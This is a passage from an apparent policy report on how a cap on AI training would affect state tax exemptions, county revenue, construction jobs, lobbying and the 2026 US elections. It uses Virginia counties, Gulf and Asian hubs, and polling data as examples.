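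The next attempts to curb tax breaks may have more support from governors, since the winners of the governor's races in Texas and Ohio campaigned against the breaks. But neither winner can simply cancel the tax breaks their state has already promised.

### What binds a state to its promise

Virginia grants the exemption through a memorandum of understanding between the company and the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's business recruitment agency. A company generally has three years to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. It can buy equipment tax-free before it meets those targets, but if it misses them, it must repay all the tax it saved, with interest.

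A training cap could trigger that penalty. If a developer bought $500 million of servers and abandoned the site before hiring enough people, it would owe about $30 million plus interest. The agency's published terms include no exception for projects that a new law stops, although an individual agreement might. Most large sites would pass $150 million of investment early in construction, so the penalty would mainly affect projects that had barely begun.

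The general exemption expires on June 30, 2035. A company can keep it until 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 by investing $100 billion and creating 2,500. When JLARC reported in 2024, only Amazon had an agreement for the extension. JLARC warned that withdrawing it could disrupt a separate grant agreement with Amazon and lead to a lawsuit. The higher thresholds give Amazon a reason to keep building. If a cap led it to stop short of $35 billion, it could lose the exemption in 2035 on all its replacement equipment, including servers not used for AI training.

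Companies usually compare costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, according to JLARC, so an exemption that expires in 2035, nine years from now, is already less attractive than a new one elsewhere.

### Whether a state gains when building stops

A state saves no money when a data center that would have been exempt is never built. If operators in Virginia bought $10 billion less equipment because of a cap, the reported cost of the exemption would fall by about $600 million, but the state would collect none of that money. It would lose the income tax from construction workers and the sales tax on their purchases.

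That loss would be noticeable but not severe. Based on the Department of Taxation's estimate, a year's investment brings the state about $200 million annually for five years. By comparison, a revised forecast in 2026 raised Virginia's expected revenue by an average of $500 million a year over three years, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). A state would benefit overall only if the land, workers and power went to businesses that paid more tax, or if residents valued lower electricity bills more than the lost revenue.

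Existing data centers are worth more to Virginia than new ones because the state has already given up the sales tax on their first round of equipment. They now pay the electricity tax, and after 2035 most would owe sales tax on replacements. Virginia so has good reason to oppose an agreement that closed existing sites, and much less reason to oppose one that limited training but let them keep running. The electricity tax is capped at $600 million, so it raises no more revenue once the industry's consumption passes about 55 TWh.

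A cap on AI training could hurt poor rural areas more than the state as a whole, because it would threaten the one kind of data center they have a realistic chance of attracting. JLARC found that places far from population centers cannot compete for data centers that serve nearby customers, but might attract AI training, which can be done almost anywhere. Virginia requires only ten jobs for the exemption in its distressed areas, yet very few projects have qualified.

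### Ireland, Johor and the Gulf

Countries outside the United States have competed for data centers by offering low taxes, land and power. Ireland drew American technology companies with a corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent, which rose to 15 percent for the largest groups in 2024. By 2023 data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Ireland expects continued tax revenue from the companies more than it expects new buildings, and most of its data centers serve customers rather than train models, so a cap on training would affect it relatively little. Ireland would also have few ways to resist a cap, because American companies operate most of the large sites and would have to obey American law, and Ireland is one of 27 members of the European Union.

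Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became a data center hub after Singapore paused new projects in 2019. Malaysia offers a 5 percent corporate tax rate for up to 15 years to companies in selected industries, including AI, under a special economic zone it agreed with Singapore in January 2025. Johor hopes to gain construction, skilled jobs and spending by foreign tenants. Some tenants are Chinese companies that cannot freely buy the best American chips at home, so Johor could plausibly be used to evade a cap if Malaysia had not joined it. But Malaysia does not make advanced AI chips, and since July 2025 it has required permits to export or reship American ones. If the United States and China both enforced a cap, Johor would lose its main suppliers and many of its customers.

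The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans and the most money of their own. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi costing more than $30 billion, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain wants more than 6 GW by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Both governments hope to build an AI industry that exports services. They would lose more of their expected growth under a cap than Ireland would, but they could use their sovereign wealth to keep building after private investors had left.

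The Gulf states still depend on the United States for chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export rules to stop companies from using overseas data centers to get around chip controls, and Trump threatened to tax American companies that build abroad. If the United States backed a cap, it could therefore prevent most of the Gulf's planned expansion by withholding chips.

Chips that had already arrived would be harder to control. Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, will have 1 GW of computing, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a week if the run uses roughly 160 gigawatt-hours. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the project and would have to follow American law, so the Emirati government would probably need to take over the site and find its own engineers to run it. It would then risk losing future chips and repairs for the sake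 of models it could train on aging hardware. The government has cooperated so far, and was one of nine American partners that pledged in November to protect sensitive AI technology. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, told The National that the country's advantage could lie in data centers that prove to be "extremely safe." A host with that reputation might do well under a cap if governments wanted the remaining training to happen where inspectors could watch it.

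## County tax revenue, jobs and the building trades

Counties usually collect far more tax from a data center than the state does, because they can tax the building and the computers every year. Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington with more than 250 data centers, is the extreme case.

### Loudoun's tax base

Loudoun County's revenue from data centers grew from $150 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. The Data Center Coalition puts the 2026 figure at about $1.3 billion, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. The Loudoun Coalition, a local group, calculates in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) that data centers account for 45 percent of all local taxes in the fiscal year 2027 budget and 69 percent of the year's increase.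 Columbia Gorge News, citing slightly older county data, reports that data centers provided nearly half of property tax revenue and 38 percent of the general fund, the county's main operating budget.

Most of this money comes from computers. Loudoun charges $0.805 per $100 of assessed value on buildings and $4.15 on equipment, more than five times as much. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* quotes the county's valuation of its data center real estate, $41 billion. At the current rate:

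$41 billion × 0.805% = $330 million

Real estate accounts for about 30 percent of the 2025 revenue, which leaves roughly $770 million from equipment. The split is approximate because the valuation and the revenue may not cover exactly the same period. In neighboring Prince William County, the two sources were almost equal in 2024, at $144.2 million from real estate and $147.1 million from equipment, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025).

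Loudoun homeowners have benefited from a real estate tax rate that fell from $1.285 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. In a presentation, *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, the county's economic development director calculated that the lower rate saves the owner of an average $735,800 home $3,531 a year (Rizer, 2025). This figure probably overstates what data centers contributed, because home values also rose, which lets a county lower its rate without collecting less from each home. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the average bill will rise by about $141 in 2026 even with the rate unchanged, although the county cut its vehicle tax to compensate.

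County officials have worried for years about depending on data center taxes. Data centers lose value and bring in less tax as they age, so the county has had to keep approving new ones to maintain revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). When development slowed early in the pandemic, the county ended up with a $60 million budget shortfall, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center alley has lessons to teach* (2025). In 2023 the supervisors created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, which is supposed to hold 10 percent of a year's data center property tax. It had $80 million through fiscal 2025, and the proposed 2026 budget added $47.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

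The county spends some of its data center tax revenue on construction, which it could postpone if revenue fell. Its six-year capital plan now takes $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million two years ago, and Loudoun Coalition says data center money is replacing new debt. The 2027 budget also adds 234 staff positions and $105 million for schools, commitments that would be harder to reverse.

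### Three years without new servers

Suppose that Loudoun assesses a server at 50 percent of its purchase price in the first year, 40 percent in the second, 30 in the third, 20 in the fourth and 10 from then on. Suppose also that operators have been spending the same amount every year and replacing each machine after five years. The five generations in use would then have assessed percentages of:

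50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 150

If operators stopped buying but kept the old machines running, the sum would fall to 110 after one year (40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 10), then to 80 and 60. Applied to the 2025 estimates, with building values unchanged, the result is:

| | Equipment tax | Building tax | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | $770 million | $330 million | $1,100 million | |
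| Year 1 | $565 million | $330 million | $895 million | −19% |
| Year 2 | $411 million | $330 million | $741 million | −33% |
| Year 3 | $308 million | $330 million | $638 million | −42% |

Loudoun County would collect about $1.03 billion less over three years. Its stabilization fund of about $128 million would cover three-fifths of the first year's shortfall. Its total reserves of about $1.4 billion could cover all three years, but only once. By the third year, the shortfall would equal almost a fifth of all local taxes, and supervisors would have to raise taxes or cut services.

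A training cap is unlikely to cause anything this severe. Operators that serve customers would still replace old machines, and Loudoun's data centers probably do relatively little frontier training, which does not have to be near users. If a cap led operators to skip a fifth of their replacements, the loss in the third year would be about $92 million, or 8 percent of data center revenue. Slower growth would affect the county sooner. It has budgeted for a 14 percent rise in data center revenue this year, and a smaller rise would leave a gap even if every existing site stayed open.

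### Counties that have given some of the tax away

Stafford County, Virginia, has agreed to refund part of Amazon's taxes until 2051. The county has approved five data center campuses. Its consultants expect gross data center revenue to grow from $4.9 million in fiscal 2027 to $168.4 million in 2034, according to Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026). In 2035, the county would keep $145.8 million after returning $21.1 million in grants. Supervisors complained that the sites tied to Amazon offered residents "almost zero upside."

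Stafford has far more to lose from a short delay than Loudoun does, because most of its planned buildings have not been built yet. A construction delay of 6 to 12 months would cut gross revenue in fiscal 2028 from $33.3 million to $3.9 million.

A rural county with a single campus would have a more volatile income. The table shows a hypothetical campus that installs $2 billion of servers at once, using the same depreciation as before and the $1.25 rate that Stafford charges on qualifying Amazon buildings.

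| Terms | Equipment tax in year 1 | Equipment tax in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun's rate, $4.15 | $41.5 million | $8.3 million |
| Stafford's Amazon rate, $1.25 | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1.25, with half refunded | $6.25 million | $1.25 million |

Under the last set of terms, a county that raised $30 million from other taxes would add 21 percent to that revenue in the first year and 4 percent in the fifth. Loudoun's revenue is steadier because its many operators buy equipment in different years, but a county with one campus has to wait for that company's next big purchase. If a cap stopped that purchase, the county would lose a large part of its budget, even though the sum would be small by Loudoun's standards.

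A county that has refunded most of a campus's tax under an abatement has less revenue at risk this year. But the county accepted low payments early on in the hope of full payments later, and it would never receive them if the campus closed before the abatement ended.

Some rural counties already depend on tax revenue from data centers. Louisa County, in central Virginia, used it to help lower its personal property tax rate. Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* reports that one county supervisor hoped to add rebates for homeowners as the revenue grew. He opposed cutting the real estate rate because businesses would benefit too. Rebates would also be easier to withdraw than a rate cut if the data center campuses stopped growing.

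### Why job estimates differ so much

Published job totals for Virginia alone range from 74,000 to 201,100. The low figure comes from JLARC's 2024 study. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry association, gives a total of 78,140 in *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*. *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), by the accounting firm PwC, gives the high figure.

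| Estimate | Operations jobs | Construction jobs | Total with knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC (2024) | 4,400 | 35,000 | 74,000 |
| NVTC, for 2023 | 12,140 | 14,240 | 78,140 |
| PwC, for 2024 | 49,000 | Counted as a knock-on effect | 201,100 |

JLARC and NVTC report similar job totals but differ on almost everything that makes them up. NVTC reports nearly three times as many people running data centers as JLARC does and fewer than half as many building them, so the similar totals are no reason to trust either one.

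The NVTC, JLARC and PwC estimates all use multipliers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the method. A model starts with the direct jobs at the site, adds indirect jobs at suppliers, then adds induced jobs at businesses where these workers spend their wages. NVTC assumes that every job inside a data center supports another 3.5 elsewhere in Virginia, so its 12,140 operations jobs become about 54,600. In JLARC's breakdown, 4,400 operations jobs become 15,000 and 35,000 construction jobs become 59,000. PwC's total is the largest partly because it includes 31,540 jobs that spending in other states supports in Virginia.

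Models of this kind estimate gross effects, without subtracting the jobs the same people would have held otherwise. This matters a great deal when electricians are scarce, because the model counts a new job even when a data center hires an electrician away from a hospital project. A better test would compare employment in counties that attracted data centers with employment in similar counties that did not.

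The number of direct jobs depends on whom researchers count. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers. About half are contractors, whom a count of the operator's own payroll would miss. A count by industry can be too high because it can include office staff who never enter a data center. The Census Bureau counted about 501,000 workers nationwide in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016, in a category that also covers web hosting and data processing firms. PwC's 49,000 direct jobs probably reflect a similarly broad definition.

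Investment per job gives a more useful comparison:

permanent jobs per $1 billion = permanent jobs ÷ investment in billions of dollars

| Basis | Permanent jobs | Investment | Jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVTC's jobs and investment | 12,140 | $203 billion | 60 |
| JLARC's operations jobs, NVTC's investment | 4,400 | $203 billion | 22 |
| Virginia's reported additions, fiscal 2025 | 1,610 | $33.2 billion | 48 |
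| Virginia's condition for an exemption until 2050 | 2,500 | $100 billion | 25 |

The fiscal 2025 row leaves out the cost of the buildings but includes replacement servers, which create hardly any new jobs. A reasonable range is 20 to 60 permanent jobs for each $1 billion. The number will probably fall as AI chips make each building more expensive without adding many staff.

Construction accounts for about 80 percent of the employment in JLARC's estimate. George Mason University's *Data Centers* (2026) therefore calls it misleading to claim tens of thousands of permanent jobs, but equally misleading to claim that data centers bring almost none. In northern Virginia, one construction project has followed another for decades.

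### How much work the building trades get

Data centers account for at least half of the hours worked by Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which covers the Washington area, and at least 40 percent of those worked by the building trades in central Ohio. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) attributes both figures to union officials. North America's Building Trades Unions, the national umbrella group, had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025. Its president, Sean McGarvey, credits data centers, power plants, and the subsidies for factories and energy projects that Congress passed under President Joe Biden.

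Members of the electricians' union Local 26 worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025, according to an Iola Register op-ed by one of its leaders, *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*. Data centers account for about half of the current hours, so without them the local would have roughly the workload it had ten years ago. At 2,000 hours a year, the difference is about 7,000 full-time jobs. An experienced electrician earns $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits.

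Unions that build power plants also benefit. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had watched plants close, recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200. A cap that led utilities to cancel gas plants would hurt these members, including any who had never worked on a data center.

Construction workers lose from a slowdown before anyone else because their work depends on how much capacity companies add each year. Suppose a region has 5 GW of data centers and is adding 1 GW a year. If a cap halves the additions, the region will have 5.5 GW after a year instead of 6, or 8 percent less. Construction workers would lose half their data center work, while the power company would sell a little less electricity than it expected and the county would collect a little less tax.

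A complete halt to new projects would take longer to affect all workers, since crews would finish the projects already under way. If projects take two years and start at an even pace, half of the data center work would remain after one year and none after two. Local 26's work would fall from 28 million hours a year to a rate of 21 million after one year and 14 million after two. The union could find other work for some members, but it took in 600 apprentices last year alone, and the newest would probably have the most trouble finding jobs.

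### What the unions want and what they have won

Building trades leaders have opposed construction moratoria in 2026 more openly than many technology executives. AP reports that they answer complaints about electricity, water and noise at local meetings and have helped fight hostile bills in Congress and state legislatures. They also repeat the technology companies' argument that the United States is in a race with China, which would apply to a cap on AI training as well as to a construction ban.

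The building trades unions suffered an early defeat in New York in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to deny permits to large AI data centers until July 2027 unless they passed a full environmental and economic review (EC&M, *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*). Matthew Aracich, who heads the building trades council on Long Island, objected that the state already had adequate safeguards and that the order would put the region at a competitive disadvantage (Aracich (2026), *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*). The state's contractors also protested (Thibault (2026), *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*). Their interests overlap with the unions' on this issue, since 42 percent of Associated Builders and Contractors members with annual revenue above $100 million have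 data center contracts.

The rest of the labor movement is divided. In Michigan, the Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, which represents more than 22,000 workers, called for a moratorium on large data centers. Its president, Ian Robinson, said in WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) that most members work in other industries and "don't derive any benefits from construction" but pay the costs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers. A week after the November elections, Portside republished Stephen Lerner's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), which calls on unions to side with data center opponents.

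Building trades unions' support for data centers can come with conditions. Some unions have formed a coalition with businesses to promote what they call "common-sense" regulation, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, thinks communities should ask developers for money for schools or changes to a project instead of simply rejecting it.

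So far the unions have won mostly work, training money and recognition. Google says that union members do most of the labor on its data centers, and it gave $10 million to a union-backed training program for electricians. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a joint statement with McGarvey's organization praising union construction workers. None of this obliges either company to use union labor on its next site. Sanders's moratorium bill would require union jobs, but only after the ban ended.

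### Whether few jobs mean little political strength

Closing a car factory puts thousands of local voters out of work, while closing a data center might eliminate 50 jobs, half of them with contractors. Critics conclude that the data center industry has few people to defend it. Its supporters reply that it lowers the tax bill of every homeowner in a place like Loudoun County and that construction unions can fill a hearing room.

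On July 22, 2026, Loudoun County's supervisors voted 6–1 to study a pause on data center applications, even though the county attorney warned that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances (Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, 2026). County staff recommended no action (FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun supervisors to discuss possible data center moratorium Tuesday*). More than 1,000 IBEW members feared for their jobs, but in September the board advanced a 12-month pause (FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*). On November 17 the board approved a pause, after the Data Center Coalition warned that developers might sue. FOX 5 DC reports that it will last 10 months, while Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports 12 months and says it also covers electrical substations.

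The vote strongly suggests that tax revenue doesn't make a county a reliable ally of the industry. Juli Briskman, the supervisor who proposed the study, sees the money as a reason to stop, and told News From The States that the county has "become fiscally over reliant on data centers." A retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to keep new data centers out, which is less than half the saving Rizer calculated.

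But the supervisors did not have to give up any current revenue. The pause applies to new applications, some pending projects may proceed, and existing data centers keep paying taxes. Many residents value the money, and some came to a public meeting in July wearing shirts that listed lower taxes and excellent schools as reasons to support the industry. They might react very differently to a proposal that would shrink the existing tax base. Low taxes seem to give homeowners much more reason to protect existing data centers than to want new ones.

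Unlike homeowners, construction workers depend on new projects, because a finished building gives them only maintenance and upgrades. They have been heard more often than they have won, at least in Loudoun and New York, where local opposition was strong. They could do better in Congress and in state legislatures, where AP found them forcing Democrats to choose between the unions and progressives who want stricter limits. A training cap would also give them longer to organize than homeowners, because union officials would notice within months that fewer projects were starting, while Loudoun's reserves could keep homeowners' taxes down for a year or more after revenue began to fall.

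## Lobbying, polls and the elections of November 2026

Construction unions are among a growing number of groups lobbying in Washington about data centers. Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, reports that more than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups lobbied the federal government on the subject between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same months of 2025. The count includes environmental groups such as the Sierra Club, so the industry's own lobbying did not necessarily double.

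The lobbyists worked on bills about who pays for new power plants and power lines, on federal rules for connecting data centers to the grid, and on Sanders's proposed moratorium. None of these measures would directly cap AI training. The filings show that energy companies can organize quickly, but they don't show how hard the companies would fight a cap on training.

### Utility money and technology money

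Companies disclose what they spend on federal lobbying but not how much goes to each issue. Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, collected totals for the last quarter of 2025, which cover every subject the companies lobbied on:

| Utilities | Spending | Technology companies | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute (trade association) | $2.33 million | Amazon | Over $4 million |
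| Exelon | $460,000 | Google | $3.4 million |
| American Electric Power | $360,000 | Oracle | Over $2 million |
| | | OpenAI | Over $1 million |
| **Total** | **$3.15 million** | **Total** | **Over $10.4 million** |

These four technology companies spent more than three times as much on lobbying as the three utility organizations. The comparison is rough because many other utilities also lobbied on data centers, and Google's filing mentioned data centers only once, in reference to foreign ones. Some utilities spend on the same scale as technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million and Southern Company $3.2 million, the most in the energy sector, according to Cama.

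Utilities and technology companies do not always want the same thing. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider whether they need new policies to stop data centers from raising other customers' rates. The Data Center Coalition turned against it after House members rewrote it to cover data centers but not other large users. A lobbyist for cooperatives and city-owned utilities told Cama that her clients want rules that protect their existing customers and still let them serve data centers. The two industries would more easily unite against a national moratorium, which would deprive utilities of new customers and technology companies of new sites.

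Cama credits the lobbying with at least preventing a national moratorium. The bill would probably have stalled anyway, because Trump strongly supports data centers and the leaders of both parties in Congress have not endorsed a moratorium.

Technology money can be much larger in elections than in lobbying. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said he spent $158 million promoting one Republican candidate for the Senate, Ken Paxton of Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). That is about 15 times what the four technology companies in the table spent on lobbying in a quarter. The sum shows how much the owner of an AI company can spend, but Musk has many other interests in Texas, so it doesn't show how much he would spend to defend data centers. He also supported Governor Greg Abbott, who lost. In Ohio, the Republican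 candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, lost too. Companies linked to data centers had given him sizable sums, as WVXU's *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium* (2026) reports.

### What voters told pollsters

In early September, The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether, in general, they supported or opposed "the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence" in the United States. Sixty-one percent opposed it and 34 percent supported it. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that people who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 49 percent in favor and 47 percent against. Of all likely voters surveyed, 56 percent favored limits on AI data centers, but only 38 percent supported a total ban on building more.

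Opposition is higher when pollsters ask about a nearby site. Embold Research, working for Heatmap Pro, asked 2,045 registered voters in mid-August about a data center near their community, and 75 percent opposed it. Only 4 percent strongly supported one, down from 13 percent a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Differences in the samples may explain some of the gap between the two polls, but proximity probably matters too.

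Voters can oppose a local data center without wanting to slow AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll that asked about both. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. But 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, while 29 percent supported one. Many of those opponents would presumably be content if the data center went somewhere else.

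The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its developers. A cap on AI training would do little about water or noise unless it also reduced construction.

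In exit polls, most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and these voters also opposed a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Supporters of a training cap therefore have a large potential audience among data center opponents. But an energy company could win over some of these opponents by promising lower bills or a site farther away.

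### Governors, commissions and local measures

Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on November 3. Their opponents in two of those states had also proposed restrictions.

| State | Winner's promise | Losing Republican's position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa: halt new projects until the legislature passes protections | Greg Abbott: had already paused grid connections and permits for an audit |
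| Ohio | Amy Acton: allow new projects only if they cover all their utility costs, use union labor and meet other conditions | Vivek Ramaswamy: welcomed data centers but wanted them to take care of their own energy needs |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms: pause construction while the state studies the effects | Rick Jackson: require local support and full payment of utility costs |

Jackson's conditions come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where they stand* (2026). Some Republicans outside these states went further. In September New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, said her next budget would include a moratorium, probably lasting several years, according to NEPM's *Ayotte opposes potential Bow data center, plans to propose statewide moratorium* (2026).

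Nine states, all historically Republican, also elected members of their utility commissions. Democrats won five of the 15 contested seats and Republicans won ten, according to Inside Climate News' *How the Blue Wave Hit Utility Commissions*. Two of the Democratic victories were in Georgia, where the party now has a 3–2 majority on a commission that was entirely Republican two years ago. Two more were in Arizona, where Republicans had held all five seats, and the fifth was in Nebraska. Republicans kept control of every commission except Georgia's and took a seat from Democrats in Louisiana, whose commission regulates Entergy's plants for Meta.

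Local voters were the most hostile to data centers. They approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that The Conversation counted as restricting data centers, though its count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the 41. In Trenton, a small city between Cincinnati and Dayton, 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers drawing more than 25 MW. Opponents of limits in the city of Oregon, Ohio, spent more than $300,000 but lost.

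The 40 victories overstate opposition in the average town, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after residents have organized against a particular project, as Trenton residents did by collecting signatures. Heatmap Pro counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centers, out of more than 20,000 in the country. A developer rejected by one town can often find another, so a statewide moratorium worries the industry more than local bans do.

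States have been slower to act. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order in July (Truthout's *New York Issues US's First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Her order generally covers projects of 50 MW or more (The National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II*, 2026). Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, chose a standard review for projects of at least 25 MW instead of a pause (CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*).

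### What the winners have done since

None of the three new governors had taken office by early December. Two days after the election, Hinojosa repeated that Texas should stop approving data centers until it has laws to protect residents. She can probably extend Abbott's pause herself, since he imposed it by executive order. Ending tax breaks or giving towns a say would require the legislature, and Republicans still control the state Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

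The Senate may support restrictions short of the moratorium Hinojosa wants. On November 12, Senator Charles Perry filed a bill that would regulate data centers' cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax abatements starting in September 2027. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that he and his 15 joint authors make up a majority of the chamber. Hinojosa has acknowledged that she probably can't stop projects the state has already approved.

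WHIO-TV's *Governor-elect Dr. Amy Acton speaks on plans for Ohio following election win* (2026) reports that Acton repeated her conditions after the election and takes office on January 11. Republicans control Ohio's legislature, but the governor appoints all five members of the state's utility commission. Scripps News (2026) suggests that this power may matter more for monthly bills than any moratorium. The appointments could also affect AEP Ohio, since the commissioners can tighten or loosen its tariff for data centers.

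Bottoms says she will order a pause as governor. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether that order would survive a legal challenge. Georgia's new commission majority has firmer authority over future power plants and rates, but it inherits the roughly 10 GW its predecessors certified in December 2025.

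### Whether data centers decided the elections

AI and data centers came last among five issues in NBC News' exit poll. Fifty-six percent of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their House vote, compared with 90 percent for government corruption and 89 percent for the cost of living. Only 23 percent called them crucial.

The ranking probably understates voters' concern about data centers somewhat, because those who blame data centers for their electricity bills might have counted that complaint under the cost of living. Brionté McCorkle, who runs Georgia Conservation Voters, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that hostility to data centers is a proxy for concern about affordability.

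Other causes clearly mattered. Gasoline averaged $4.11 a gallon on Election Day, a record for the date, largely because of the war with Iran. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in a survey of about 80,000 voters, around four in ten said they were voting for Congress to express opposition to Trump. Democrats also gained among young and Hispanic voters and independents across the country, which a dispute over building sites in Texas or Ohio can't easily explain.

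The size of Hinojosa's victory makes it hard to credit to data centers alone. She won by about 57 to 41 percent, and each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes:

voters who would have had to switch = (57% − 41%) ÷ 2 = 8%

If 23 percent of Texans considered the issue crucial, the same share as among voters nationally, about a third of them would have had to abandon Abbott because of it. That seems unlikely, since many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway and Abbott had imposed a pause himself.

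The best statistical case for the other side comes from The Conversation's researchers, who found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who already preferred Democrats may have adopted the party's view of data centers, so the survey can't establish which came first. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opinion became more partisan during the first half of 2026. In the Times and Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans about as much as Democrats to handle the issue, 42 percent to 40. Most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican, according to CBS News.

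Party primaries show the electoral effect of data centers more clearly than general elections do, because a national swing between the parties cannot decide a primary. In June, Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost the Republican primary 43 to 34 percent after championing Stratos, a proposed AI campus of up to 9 GW. He was the longest-serving Senate president in the state's history and had won earlier races easily. Two county commissioners who supported Stratos also lost, and data centers are very likely the reason all three lost their seats.

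The effect of data centers on the commission races is harder to judge. Georgia and Arizona have the most data center development of the nine states that voted, and Democrats won four of the five seats there. Jared Heern, a political scientist who studies these commissions, thinks data centers contributed. But most of the other states are also much more Republican, so Democrats might have done better in Georgia and Arizona than elsewhere even without the issue. Overall, data centers probably helped Democrats in many places and decided a few contests, but the party would have had a good year anyway.

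A politician voting on an AI treaty might not wait for better evidence. Adams's defeat and 40 successful ballot measures are enough to make support for data centers look politically dangerous, which weakens the energy companies' threat to punish anyone who votes for a cap.

### Utilities' money and their regulators

A utility has an unusually strong reason to give money to state politicians, because a handful of commissioners decide its prices and profit. Louisiana is one of six states that let regulated utilities contribute directly to candidates for the commission. By late September, the Republican candidates in its two commission races had raised a combined $1.26 million and the two Democrats less than $40,000, Inside Climate News reports. Heern thinks the gap probably influenced the result. Utilities were not the only reason for the gap, since one Republican winner, Stephanie Hilferty,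 took substantial donations from companies and executives connected to utilities, but the other, John Atkins, pledged to take nothing from the utilities he would regulate.

Banning contributions does not keep money out of these races. Georgia restricts utilities' political donations, yet spending on its commission election reached a record. Much of the outside money there came from Powering Georgia's Future, a group that supported Republicans. In Arizona, outside groups spent more on the Democrats than on the Republicans. Total outside spending in the two states exceeded $7 million.

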